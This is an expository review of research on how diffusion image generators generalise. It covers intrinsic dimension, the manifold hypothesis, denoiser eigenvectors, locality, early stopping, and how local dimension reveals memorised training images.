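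Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, review results in which a diffusion model's error falls at a rate set by the intrinsic dimension, even though the model never learns that dimension. The number of denoising steps needed to generate an image can also depend mainly on the intrinsic dimension. If the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold and nothing is known about the smoothness of their density, the best possible Wasserstein error with n training samples falls as n^(−1/d).

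Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026), in *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, prove that diffusion models achieve roughly this rate without assuming that the data lie on a manifold. They count the balls of radius ε needed to cover nearly all of the probability, and define dimension by how fast this number grows as ε shrinks to zero. This definition applies to surfaces with corners and crossings, to fractals and to distributions without a sharp boundary.

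When the error falls as n^(−1/d), halving it takes 2^d times as much data, as does halving the distance between neighbouring pictures. The proof splits the model's error into several parts. One is the distance between the training set and the true distribution, which already falls as n^(−1/d), and the proof shows that the others can be made as small. A model that only memorised its training set would therefore satisfy the same guarantee. In the theorem, the network learns the score of the noisy training set, and generation stops at a noise level comparable to the distance between neighbouring training pictures. The theorem thus explains how a diffusion model can approximate the true distribution as well as its training set does, but not how it can produce new pictures.

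The number of pixels, D, also affects the size of the network in the theorem, which grows as a power of n with an exponent that increases with D. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are simpler than the U-Nets and transformers people use.

They also ran a small experiment with pictures of basenjis, soap bubbles and goldfish. They generated the pictures with BigGAN using 10 or 100 free input numbers, reduced them to 28 by 28 pixels and trained diffusion models on 1,000 to 10,000 of them. The models trained on pictures made with 10 free inputs had consistently better FID scores, and the gap widened slightly as the training sets grew. But they trained every model for 50 passes through its data, so models with the largest training set got about ten times as many updates as those with the smallest. They also computed each FID from only 256 generated pictures. With so few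 pictures the score is too high, and probably more so when the pictures are more varied, which would make the models trained on pictures made with 100 free inputs look worse than they were.

### Whether the coarse scales are enough

All of these guarantees define dimension in the limit of small distances. A generator does not need to be accurate at that scale, because viewers cannot see differences much smaller than one brightness step. The thousands of dimensions that Guth and colleagues measured at low noise might therefore be irrelevant to learning, if a network only has to learn the coarser structure of photographs.

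Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, provide the mathematics for an argument of this kind. At a low noise variance t, the score at a noisy picture x near a smooth surface is approximately

(closest point on the surface − x)/t + terms that stay bounded as t shrinks.

The part in brackets describes where the surface is. The bounded terms describe its curvature and how probability varies along it. As the noise falls, the part in brackets grows without limit, so an inaccurate score can still point to the surface but give the wrong probabilities along it.

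Finding the surface can also take much less data than learning the distribution on it. Koulakis and Seibold explain that the error in locating a surface of smoothness β from n noise-free samples can fall as n^(−β/d), compared with n^(−1/d) for learning a general distribution. The error falls as n^(−1/d) when fitting flat patches and n^(−2/d) when fitting curved ones.

Shen and colleagues judge a generator by its coverage: it covers the surface at resolution δ if every ball of radius δ on the surface receives at least a fixed share of its true probability. A training set of N pictures covers the surface only at a resolution of about N^(−1/d), where d is the surface's dimension, because smaller balls can be empty. They prove that a diffusion model with a coarse score comes very close to a distribution that covers the surface at a resolution of N^(−β/(4d)), where β is the surface's smoothness.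 This is finer than the training set's resolution if β is greater than 4. With ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures and d = 43, and leaving out constants, the training set's resolution is 0.72, while the model's would be 0.85 for β = 2 and 0.19 for β = 20. This explanation therefore also relies on high smoothness, though of the surface and not of the probabilities.

The proof assumes that d is known, that the surface has no edges and a reach above a known value, and that the probability along it is nowhere close to zero. At low noise, the network must also belong to a class of functions built to behave like a squared distance to a smooth surface, which Shen and colleagues call the most important restriction in their framework. In their training runs, generated samples moved close to the data surface early, and the model began copying training data later. This fits the theory but does not test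 the rates.

Even at coarse scales, the measured dimensions of photographs are too high to explain how much data is needed. Ignoring the finest scales removes thousands of dimensions, but the average is still 970 when the noise is 46 brightness steps and 160 when it is 256. With β = 2, halving the squared error at 160 dimensions would take 2^41, or about 2 trillion, times as much data.

The proof also needs learning to be easy at high noise. Adding noise to the training pictures blurs them together, and Shen and colleagues show that the difference between the blurred training set and the blurred true distribution shrinks as 1/N, whatever the dimension. However, the constant in front of 1/N depends on the noise level and the surface, and is enormous for photographs.

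To see why, suppose that someone adds noise to one of M photographs and asks you which one it was. If you can usually tell, the noisy versions of different photographs hardly overlap. A training set much smaller than M then looks like a collection of separate clouds, and the best denoiser for it simply returns the nearest training picture. The largest M for which you can usually tell is about e^I, where I is the mutual information between the clean and the noisy picture. Information theory gives I as half the integral of E(s)/s² over all noise variances s above t, where E(s) is the average squared error of the optimal denoiser. Since E cannot fall as the noise grows, I is at least

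½ · E(t)/t,

which is half the average effective dimensionality at noise variance t. The blurred training set can therefore resemble the blurred distribution only if N is at least about e^(d/2), where d is now this effective dimensionality.

An effective dimensionality of 160 would need e^80, or about 5 × 10^34, pictures, and one of 970 would need about 10^210. With 1.28 million pictures, the effective dimensionality can be at most 28. These figures are averages, and simple pictures on blank backgrounds need far fewer examples. The figures also assume that the network's denoising errors are close to the best possible.

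In that case, the noise must have a standard deviation of at least 2.4 times the range from black to white before 64 by 64 colour photographs get down to 28 dimensions. That much noise moves a picture by about 265, in units of that range, although no two such pictures are more than 111 apart. The proof also requires noisy pictures to stay within the reach of the surface, which is at most about 55 for a closed surface of such pictures. For photographs and a training set of this size, no noise level satisfies both requirements.

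Real networks do much better than this calculation allows. The two networks that Guth and colleagues trained on separate sets of 100,000 pictures agreed closely, although the blurred training sets would have been almost entirely distinct. The networks must therefore combine information from different pictures in a way that blurring does not. Agreement also took more data to reach for high-probability pictures, which have fewer effective dimensions, than for the others. This is the opposite of what you would expect if dimension set the amount of data needed, although the comparison used the probabilities that the networks assigned, not their denoising errors.

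### Inferring dimension from a learning curve

If the error falls as n^(−2β/(2β+d)), you can also work backwards from how fast a network improves to find d. Yan, Lai and Liao (2026), in *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising*, did this for networks that compress a noisy picture into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the clean one. For data on a d-dimensional manifold, they proved that the squared error is at most a sum of three terms:

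- a term proportional to n^(−2/(d+2)) · log⁴ n, which shrinks with more data
- a term proportional to d/D times the total noise variance, from noise along the surface
- a very small term for noisy pictures that end up too far from the surface.

The first exponent is the standard rate with β = 1. The number of pixels, D, does not affect this exponent, but the term is multiplied by D² · log³ D, which is about 180 million for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. If the data lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions, the largest dimension determines the guaranteed rate.

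They first tested the prediction on shapes of known dimension. They divided the error by log⁴ n and measured the slope of the result against n on logarithmic axes. The slope was −0.67 for a circle and −0.50 for a sphere, as predicted. It was −0.53 for a rolled-up sheet, where theory gives −0.50, and −0.48 for a three-dimensional sphere, where theory gives −0.40.

They then trained on MNIST, on faces under varying lighting (Extended Yale B) and on scans of healthy retinas (OCTMNIST). If the slope is −a, the inferred dimension is 2/a − 2. The table gives each noise level as the length of the noise divided by the length of the clean picture.

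| Dataset | Noise level | Slope | Inferred dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.34 | −0.166 | 10.0 |
| MNIST | 0.56 | −0.234 | 6.6 |
| Yale B | 0.36 | −0.151 | 11.2 |
| Yale B | 0.60 | −0.111 | 16.1 |
| OCTMNIST | 0.16 | −0.236 | 6.5 |
| OCTMNIST | 0.48 | −0.259 | 5.7 |

Yan and colleagues also estimated the dimension of the retinas directly, using nearest neighbours, and got between 10 and 11.5. They did not expect the two kinds of estimate to match. For MNIST, the inferred dimensions are somewhat below the nearest-neighbour estimates of 13 to 14 and far below Stanczuk and colleagues' diffusion-based estimates, which reach 152 for the digit 9.

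The inferred dimension fell with noise for MNIST, as it should if dimension depends on scale, but it rose for the faces and hardly changed for the retinas. This may be partly due to error that more data cannot remove, which flattens the end of a learning curve and so raises the inferred dimension.

The inferred dimensions also depend on how the slopes are fitted. Yan and colleagues divided the error by log⁴ n before fitting the slopes for the artificial shapes, but they appear not to have done this for the real images. Dividing would make the MNIST slope steeper by about 0.41 over the range they used, 6,000 to 60,000 images. The inferred dimension of MNIST at the lower noise level would then fall from 10 to 1.5, which is too low for digits that vary in thickness, slant and shape.

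Above all, the calculation assumes that β = 1. For a general β, a slope of −a gives

d = 2β(1/a − 1),

so a learning curve determines only the ratio d/β. The MNIST curve at the lower noise level fits 10 dimensions with β = 1, 20 with β = 2 and 150 with β = 15. The last value is close to Stanczuk and colleagues' estimate for the 9s, so the same curve is compatible with both the lowest and the highest estimates for these digits.

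## What image denoisers rely on when they generalise

Networks trained on separate sets of photographs can agree only if each learns something from its own pictures that also holds for pictures it has never seen. Most current work on what they learn starts from a 2024 study by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, who examined how trained networks remove noise and then looked for kinds of picture on which the networks fail.

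### Two networks that generate the same face

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a U-Net denoiser with 7.6 million weights on sets of 1 to 100,000 celebrity photographs, each reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. When trained on one photograph, the network memorised it and denoised other faces badly. As the training set grew, the error rose on training photographs and fell on new ones. At 100,000 photographs, the two errors matched at every noise level.

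They then removed near-duplicates, trained one network on each of two sets with no picture in common, and had both generate faces from the same starting noise. With 100 pictures or fewer per set, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, the results looked like training faces distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face, and it did not resemble any picture in either set. In some cases, though, the two networks began generating the same picture but diverged about halfway through.

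The result also held for photographs of bedrooms and for a plain convolutional network with 700,000 weights. That network needed only 20,000 bedroom photographs at 32 by 32 pixels. Larger pictures needed more data, but the amount grew more slowly than the number of pixels. Going from 80 to 160 pixels a side took far fewer additional pictures than going from 40 to 80.

Two networks that agree can still both be wrong, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues also looked at the denoisers themselves.

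### Shrinkage in an adaptive basis

Their networks contain no additive constants, so the output for a noisy picture y equals a matrix multiplied by y. This matrix is the denoiser's Jacobian, whose trace measures effective dimensionality on average. In trained networks it is approximately symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular directions e₁, e₂, … (its eigenvectors), each with an eigenvalue λ. The denoised picture is then

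Σ λ_k · (component of y along e_k) · e_k.

The network in effect splits the noisy picture into components along a set of directions, called a basis, then multiplies each component by its eigenvalue and adds the results. An eigenvalue of 1 leaves a component unchanged, 0.3 keeps 30% of it, and 0 removes it. This operation is called shrinkage. The best denoiser for a Gaussian distribution also shrinks components, but it uses the same basis for every picture. A trained network's basis is adaptive, meaning that it changes with the picture.

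A good basis concentrates the clean picture in a few directions. Suppose the clean picture has a component of size c along some direction, and the noise has variance t. Keeping that direction lets in an average squared error of t, while deleting it loses c². The best choice is therefore to keep the directions where c² is greater than t. If there are M of them, the total error is roughly

M · t + (the sum of c² over the deleted directions).

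If a picture's content is spread evenly over all directions, the denoiser makes a large error whichever directions it keeps. The network has to find a suitable basis from the noisy picture alone, which is difficult.

For a face with noise of 0.15 per pixel, the eigenvectors were wave patterns, some running along the contours of the face and others filling its smooth regions. The waves became finer as the eigenvalue fell. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call this a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis, though they have no formal definition of it. They suspect that convolution, which applies the same small filters everywhere, produces the waves, and that the functions that replace negative values with zero bend them to follow the image.

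This basis might appear because it is the best one for faces, or because the network tends to produce it whatever the data. To test which, they trained networks on artificial pictures for which they knew how well an ideal denoiser would do.

### Pictures with regular contours

The first artificial pictures consist of smooth regions separated by smooth curves. A number α describes how smooth the regions and curves are. In the best known basis for such pictures, the k-th largest squared component falls as k^(−(α+1)). It stays above the noise variance t until k reaches about t^(−1/(α+1)), so M grows at this rate as the noise falls. Multiplying M by t gives the error, which falls as

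t^(α/(α+1)).

No denoiser can make the error fall faster on this class of pictures.

| Pictures | Exponent of the error | Growth in directions kept when t falls 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.50 | 32 times |
| α = 2 | 0.67 | 10 times |
| α = 4 | 0.80 | 4 times |
| A smooth surface of fixed dimension | 1 | none |

Networks trained on 100,000 such pictures closely matched the theoretical exponents, and the networks' eigenvectors were waves within the regions and along the boundary. The error could still exceed the optimum by a constant factor, because the exponent describes only how fast the error falls with the noise. The result matters for the manifold hypothesis because these pictures have no fixed dimension. Their number of effective dimensions grows without limit as the noise falls, yet the networks' error fell at close to the optimal rate.

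### Disks

The second kind of picture shows a disk, and the pictures vary in the disk's horizontal and vertical position, its size, its brightness and the brightness of the background. These five numbers make the pictures a curved five-dimensional manifold. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would therefore keep only the five tangent directions, and its error would be 5t.

The first five eigenvectors of a U-Net trained on 100,000 disks closely matched the tangent directions. But the network also kept part of the noise in other directions, which were waves in the background and along the disk's edge. The number of these directions rose as the noise fell, so the error fell more slowly than t.

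Curvature cannot be the whole reason. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also trained a network on pictures of a single face at different brightnesses, which lie on a straight ray with one dimension and no curvature. The first eigenvector was the face itself, but the network again kept wave patterns that an ideal denoiser would delete. Here the error fell at the right rate but stayed above the optimum. The researchers saw similar extra waves with a two-dimensional family of sine patterns.

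### Faces with shuffled pixels

The third test used 100,000 faces whose pixels had all been shuffled in the same random way. An ideal denoiser would do as well on these as on ordinary faces, because it could put the pixels back in order, remove the noise and shuffle them again. The trained network's error was much higher than on ordinary faces and fell more slowly as the noise decreased. Once unshuffled, its eigenvectors still showed waves adapted to the face, though noisier and less well aligned with it, so the network had learned some of the structure despite the shuffling.

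This test is more informative about dimension than the disks are. The distance between two pictures is computed from a sum over pixels, so shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way leaves all distances unchanged. The local dimension at every radius, the volume, the curvature, the reach and the best possible denoising error therefore stay the same too. An explanation based only on these quantities predicts that shuffled faces are as easy to learn as ordinary ones.

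Shuffling the pixels destroys an image's spatial arrangement. Kadkhodaie and colleagues infer that their networks favour patterns that follow regular contours and regions, even when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface for which other patterns would work better. The original and shuffled faces have the same dimension, so low dimension alone cannot explain how convolutional networks learn faces, though it could still be necessary.

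### Transformers

Many recent image generators are transformers, and they seem not to rely on harmonic bases. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the eigenvector analysis on a transformer that treats each pixel of a 32 by 32 picture as a separate unit. Its eigenvectors were sparse, scattered patterns, whether it was trained on 10 pictures or 100,000. A U-Net trained on 100,000 pictures showed the expected waves.

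The transformer generalised at least as well. An and colleagues measured the gap between each network's denoising quality on training pictures and on new ones. With 100,000 training pictures, the gap was small for both networks. With 1,000 or 10,000, it was clearly smaller for the transformer, although both used the same amount of computation. Harmonic bases are therefore not necessary for generalisation.

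An and colleagues looked for an alternative in the transformer's attention layers, where each unit's new value is a weighted average over all units. With 10 training pictures, the weights hardly depended on a unit's position, but with 100,000, each unit drew mainly on its neighbours. The researchers then forced this behaviour by restricting the first six of twelve layers to windows between 3 and 13 pixels wide. The gap shrank in every comparison, across six collections of pictures and two network sizes. The generated pictures also improved with 10,000 training pictures, but with 100,000 they were about as good as before or slightly worse, as expected if the network had already learned to rely on nearby units.

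### Locality built into the network

A denoiser that sets each pixel using only the area around it does not have to learn a distribution over whole images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) work out the consequences in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*.

The best denoiser for a finite training set returns a weighted average of the training pictures, with more weight on those that match the noisy picture more closely. At low noise, one training picture gets nearly all the weight, so a generator built on this denoiser can only copy training pictures. If each output pixel depends only on a window of the noisy picture around it, the weights depend on how well that window matches the same window in each training picture, so different parts of the output can draw on different training pictures. If the rule is also the same everywhere, as in a convolutional network, a window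 can match any position in any training picture. The generator then produces a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally.

A denoiser that applies the same rule at every position but uses the whole image, rather than a small window around each pixel, can only produce shifted copies of the training images, so that rule alone is not enough for generalisation.

Whole photographs looked impossible to learn because data with d effective dimensions requires at least about e^(d/2) examples. Windows also remove this obstacle. A window of 8 by 8 pixels covers 1/64 of a 64 by 64 colour photograph. If the photograph's 970 effective dimensions at t = 0.03 are spread evenly, the window has about 15 of them and needs only about 2,000 examples. The real figure is higher because the window lacks information from its surroundings, but 100,000 photographs contain 325 million windows of this size.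 At the lower noise level t = 0.001, an 8 by 8 window has about 52 effective dimensions and would need more than 10^11 examples, while a 4 by 4 window would need only about 600. The window therefore has to shrink as the noise falls, and trained networks use smaller neighbourhoods at lower noise.

Kamb and Ganguli's formula needs no training, except that they set one window size per noise level by comparison with a trained network. It predicted the individual images generated by small convolutional networks with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 across four image datasets, where 1 is a perfect prediction. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) finds that, except at high noise levels, averages over patches are closer to the outputs of trained networks than the best denoiser for the training set is.

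The theory also gives a second explanation for pictures of people with the wrong number of limbs, an error that Wang and Wang's approach would attribute to varying dimension. Late in generation, the windows are too small to show how many limbs the rest of the picture already contains.

For U-Nets with attention layers, the median r² on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.77. Kamb and Ganguli think that attention assembles the local mosaics into coherent objects. Mosaics alone therefore don't fully explain the larger models that people use. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the approach to models of symbol sequences. It yielded a theory for models that corrupt data by replacing symbols at random, but locality and sameness across positions were not enough for models that hide symbols instead.

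### Locality learned from the data

Transformers have no built-in windows, and the window of most U-Nets covers the whole image. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that networks learn locality from the correlations between pixels.

The analysis starts from the best linear denoiser, the Wiener filter, which uses only the data's mean and covariance. In varied photographs, the correlation between two pixels falls with distance, so the filter estimates each pixel mainly from its neighbours. In centred portraits, the two eyes resemble each other, so the filter uses one eye to denoise the other. Trained networks of different designs showed patterns that closely matched the filter's in both cases.

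Lukoianov and colleagues also edited training images, too slightly for a viewer to notice, so that chosen distant pixels became correlated. Networks trained on these images developed the corresponding long-range dependence. This is strong evidence that the data at least partly determine which pixels a network uses.

The Wiener filter predicted a trained U-Net's output better than earlier formulas that modify the ideal denoiser. Replacing Kamb and Ganguli's square windows with regions derived from the covariance gave the best predictions and removed the need to measure a window size on a trained network. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) shows that the resulting denoiser belongs to a broader family of such formulas.

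Learning a covariance does not involve the curse of dimensionality. The covariance of 64 by 64 grey pictures has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and 100,000 photographs supply 410 million pixel values to estimate them from. But networks learn more than the covariance. In the comparison with a Gaussian of the same spectrum, a trained network's error on photographs at t = 0.03 was less than half that of the best linear filter.

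Shuffled faces are a problem for a purely statistical account. Shuffling the pixels only reorders the rows and columns of the covariance matrix, so a network that just learned the data's correlations would do as well as before, but the convolutional network did worse. In the revised version of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues accept that the architecture affects image quality, but say that its main role is to capture patterns already present in the data. The shuffling result suggests that, in convolutional networks, the architecture also determines which correlations the network can learn easily.

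### Equal dimension, unequal results

A cleaner test of dimension holds it fixed and changes only the direction of the data. Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2026) did this in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, using 16 by 16 pixel pictures. Each dataset contained 10,000 copies of one pattern at random strengths, so it formed a straight line in 256-dimensional space. They trained a separate U-Net on each of hundreds of patterns and measured how closely the generated pictures followed the true distribution.

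The results varied a great deal, even though the datasets differed only by a rotation of pixel space. The U-Net did better on patterns confined to a small area, especially near the border, than on waves that filled the image. Some of this difference comes from ordinary design choices, such as how the network enlarges and pads its feature maps. A diffusion transformer also learned points on a sphere better in one subspace than in another of the same dimension, consistently over repeated trials.

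Floros and colleagues could predict the preferences before training. They averaged the outputs of untrained networks and found the directions in which those outputs were strongest. Patterns along the weakest directions tended to be the easiest to learn. In a simplified linear model, they traced this to the randomness of training steps, which is larger along the strong directions and keeps the network from settling.

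These results support the inference from shuffled faces that direction matters as well as dimension. They don't fit well with a simple bias towards regular patterns, because the U-Net performed poorly on the smoothest waves. But lines through pixel space are so unlike photographs that the same biases may not apply to photographs.

*On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) compares three large transformers trained on compressed versions of ImageNet pictures. The networks that generated better pictures had larger top eigenvalues in their Jacobians, especially in the early and middle steps of generation, but the denoising errors of all three were practically indistinguishable. Estimates of average effective dimensionality based on those errors would therefore also have been nearly the same. Picture quality can vary with how strongly a network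 responds along a few directions, even when its total response across all directions is nearly unchanged.

Graikos and colleagues then changed the eigenvalues during training. Strengthening a small model's response along the main directions lowered its FID from 59.8 to 54.4, weakening its response to random directions lowered it to 56.1, and doing both lowered it to 52.4. Weakening the response to random directions too much made the pictures worse, because it also reduced the useful responses. These results fit the description of a denoiser as selective shrinkage, but they do not favour harmonic bases over locality, because the experiments did not compare the two and used compressed pictures whose coordinates are not pixels.

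### Stopping before memorisation

A network that completely minimised its training error would copy its training pictures, whatever its inductive biases. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks avoid this mainly because training stops before copying begins. The experiments trained U-Nets with about 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 grey faces of 32 by 32 pixels. The quality of the generated faces levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training pictures. Copies began to appear only after about 300 steps per training picture, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 pictures and about 10 million for 32,768.

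By these figures, a network trained on fewer than about 330 pictures starts copying them before it generates good faces, and each added picture lets it train longer before copying starts. With ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, a network of this kind could train for nearly 400 million steps before copying. The delay remained when every step used the whole training set, so it does not depend only on how often the network sees each picture.

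Bonnaire and colleagues attribute generalisation to networks learning smooth functions first. The best denoiser for a finite training set has a smooth part, which is close to the best denoiser for the true distribution, and a jagged part, which depends on the particular training pictures. The jagged part takes longer to learn when there are more pictures. In a simplified model, they derived separate timescales for learning the two parts.

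Training time also complicates the comparison between transformers and U-Nets. An and colleagues trained every network for 400,000 steps, which is 400 steps per picture with 1,000 training pictures but 4 with 100,000. Slower memorisation may explain part of the transformer's advantage on small training sets and part of the benefit of windows.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, tested several of these explanations on CIFAR-10. They trained U-Nets with between 3 million and 201 million weights on 2,048 to 16,384 pictures, and varied the learning rate and the number of pictures per step. The training time before memorisation began was again proportional to the number of training pictures. They consider it largely settled why large models rarely copy.

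Limited capacity explains generalisation less well. Adding training images delayed memorisation and improved the best quality the networks reached before it. Larger networks memorised sooner but also reached better quality. If generalisation depended only on the ratio of weights to training images, they should have done worse.

During training, the distance between the generated and real distributions unexpectedly fell, rose and fell again, and Marion and Wu could not find the cause. They had guessed that the network learns coarse structure before fine detail, but splitting the error by noise level showed no clear pattern. FID measured against the training pictures was also almost the same as FID measured against held-out pictures throughout, even as the network went from making new pictures to making copies. FID therefore cannot show whether a model generalises, so the FID improvements from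 attention windows do not on their own show that the windows help generalisation.

Training time explains why networks do not copy their training images, but not why what they learn before they would start copying is useful. For example, it does not explain why a network would denoise ordinary faces better than shuffled ones. Marion and Wu agree that this is the main open question. They used only U-Nets because comparing architectures fairly is difficult, so their experiments do not test harmonic bases or locality.

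### Photographs as fields of weakly dependent pixels

The success of local denoisers would make sense if distant parts of a photograph gave little information about each other. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* formalises this idea in a theorem. It models a picture as a Markov random field, in which two regions are independent once you know the pixels that separate them. For example, if you cut a small region out of a photograph of a cat, the 12-pixel border around the gap may be enough to show that the missing part is the cat's face, and the rest of the photograph then adds little information.

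Link every pair of pixels that depend on each other directly, and let r be the size of the largest group in which every pixel is linked to every other. The best possible error in learning the density from n pictures then falls as

n^(−1/(2+r)),

compared with n^(−1/(2+D)) without this structure. The number of pixels drops out, and the pictures do not have to lie near a manifold. Each pixel can vary freely, so the distribution can have full dimension.

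Halving the error takes 2^(2+r) times as much data, where r is the number of pixels in the largest group. That is 2,048 times as much for a 3 by 3 patch and about 7 × 10¹⁹ times as much for an 8 by 8 patch. Because distant pixels are independent, the exponent depends on the size of the patch rather than the whole picture, but the data needed still grows exponentially with the number of pixels in the patch. The theorem also does not account for the similarity between patches from different parts of a picture, which gives a convolutional network many more examples.

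The evidence for the independence assumption is limited too. In small CIFAR-10 photographs, two pixels a few columns apart were almost uncorrelated given the value of a pixel next to one of them. This test covered only a few pairs, and pixels can be uncorrelated without being independent. Larger patterns, such as the symmetry between two eyes, violate the assumption unless the linked groups are large.

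### The reply from low dimension

Defenders of the manifold hypothesis can accept much of this. On disks, the network's five strongest directions were the tangent directions, so it identified the surface, and the extra waves only made it less efficient. The formula for the denoising error also shows that a denoiser succeeds only if a few directions hold most of the picture, and a harmonic basis is one way to achieve that.

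Their second argument concerns the timing of training. Shen and colleagues' theory of coarse scores implies that a network can locate a surface long before it learns how probability varies along it. Marion and Wu also cite Farghly and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that the smoothing in diffusion training adapts to the shape of the data, and so favours solutions that follow the surface over ones that copy individual training images. On this view, the network learns the manifold before it starts to memorise.

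Neither argument fully explains the results on shuffled faces. Shuffling doesn't change the dimension of the surface the images lie on, yet the network learns that surface much less well. A successful denoiser may have found a low-dimensional surface, but its ability to find one also depends on the network's design.

A better reply combines low dimension with locality. Neighbouring pixels within a patch are strongly dependent, and the direct evidence for manifolds is strongest at this scale. About four numbers are enough to describe a high-contrast patch of 3 by 3 pixels. If r could be 4 instead of 9 in the theorem, halving the error would take 64 times as much data instead of 2,048. The theorem does not cover this case, but *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* presents its result as an addition to the manifold hypothesis on similar grounds, with low dimension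 accounting for the structure within a patch and independence accounting for the rest. In this version of the hypothesis, learning depends on the dimension of a patch, which can stay small even when the dimension of the whole photograph is in the thousands.

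## Local dimension and the copying of training images

Image generators mostly produce new pictures, but some outputs reproduce all or part of a training image, which can breach privacy or copyright. A network shifts from copying to generalising as its training set grows, but this describes the network as a whole and doesn't show which images it copies. Several researchers have proposed that the local dimension around an image shows whether the network copies it.

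### Too few dimensions around an image

Ross, Kamkari and colleagues propose the manifold memorisation hypothesis in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024). The images that a trained generator can produce form a surface, which may differ from the surface of real images. Under this hypothesis, a generator has memorised an image when the generator's surface has too few dimensions around that image. If it can produce a certain photograph only in one exact version, its surface has dimension zero there. If it can change the colour of one object and nothing else, the dimension is small but positive.

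A model can copy a training image for two reasons. In overfitting-driven memorisation, the model's local dimension at the image is lower than the true one. For example, a photograph of a dog could vary in hundreds of ways, but the model has learned only one version of it. In data-driven memorisation, the model's dimension is right, and the true dimension is itself low. For example, a poster that appears online in thousands of identical copies has a share of the probability at a single point, so a perfect model would reproduce it too. More training data should help in the first case but not in the second.

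Ross and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and on generators trained on CIFAR-10. They found that copied images tended to have lower estimated dimension. Image complexity is a confounder, because a plain picture, such as one of a blank wall, has few dimensions whether or not the model copied it. Telling copying from simplicity requires the true dimension, which nobody knows for photographs.

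Comparing training images with held-out images avoids this problem, because both come from the same distribution and have the same true dimension on average. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, measured how much larger a network's denoising error is on held-out images than on training images at the same noise level. Effective dimensionality is proportional to the denoising error, so if the error is 20% higher on held-out images, the network has roughly 1.2 times as many effective dimensions around them as around its training images.

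They found such a gap in every model they tested, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller datasets, and it was largest at intermediate noise, dropping sharply on either side. Networks therefore lose some dimensions around their training images even when they mostly generate new pictures. But the gap is an average over many images, so it can't show which images a network will reproduce.

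### Which pixels are fixed

Local dimension also does not show which parts of an image can vary. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, compare two generated images of 64 by 64 pixels that both have a local dimension of 64. The first can vary in shape, pose and lighting across the whole frame. The second is a partial copy of a training image, because it can vary only inside one patch of 8 by 8 pixels, while the other 4,032 pixels are fixed and match the training image.

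They therefore examine each pixel separately. Let c be the curvature of the log probability along one pixel, meaning how sharply the probability falls when only that pixel changes. Given a picture with noise of variance t, the variance that remains in the clean value of this pixel is

t − t²c.

If the pixel is free to vary, c is close to 0 and the variance is close to t, and if the pixel is fixed, c is close to 1/t and the variance is close to 0. Dividing the variance by t gives 1 − tc, the pixel's diagonal entry in the denoiser's Jacobian. The sum of these entries over all pixels is the trace, which is the effective dimensionality, so each entry is one pixel's share of it.

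Pixels can be fixed for reasons other than copying. If a caption asks for a black background, for example, the background should be black every time. Kim and Lee remove this effect by subtracting the curvature of a model that fits the data less closely, either the same network without the caption or a less-trained version of it. On Stable Diffusion, the remaining curvature matched the known copied regions better than an earlier method based on the network's attention layers did.

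Kim and Lee also divide the two kinds of memorisation differently from Ross and colleagues, who count memorisation caused by duplicated training images as data-driven. Kim and Lee treat duplication as a bias in data collection. In their view, the true distribution doesn't contain the extra copies, so they attribute the reproduction of the poster to the model.

### How dimensions appear and disappear during generation

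The local dimension around an image changes while a diffusion model generates it. In *Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps*, Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2024) divide generation by a trained network into three phases. Their theory covers data with a Gaussian distribution on an m-dimensional flat surface. For noise of variance t, the optimal denoiser then multiplies the component along a direction of variance λ by λ/(λ + t).

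- In the trivial phase, the noise variance t is far above every λ. All the factors are close to 0, and the picture moves towards a single point.
- In the manifold coverage phase, t falls past the variances one after another. The widest directions open first, and the sampler settles how far pictures spread along each.
- In the manifold consolidation phase, t is below every variance on the surface. All m factors are close to 1 and the rest are 0, so the sampler only moves the picture onto the surface.

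The contrast between two directions is greatest when t equals the square root of the product of their variances. For variances of 1 and 0.01, this is t = 0.1, where the factors are 0.91 and 0.09. Ventura and colleagues use the phases to explain why diffusion models avoid a fault of some older generators, which learn the surface but get the probabilities along it wrong. Diffusion models settle the probabilities in the second phase, before the surface becomes sharp in the third. The phases blend into each other, and the variances in photographs form a continuous range, so there are no clear steps between groups of directions.

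In these three phases the dimension only rises, from 0 to m. Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024), in *Losing dimensions*, argue that a network that has overfitted goes through a further stage, which they call geometric memorisation, in which the dimension falls again as the noise gets very low. In their test case, the data had 30 coordinates but varied in only seven directions, two with variance 1 and five with variance 0.3. As the noise fell, a network trained on 500 points first showed the two higher-variance directions, then all seven, then only the five lower-variance ones.

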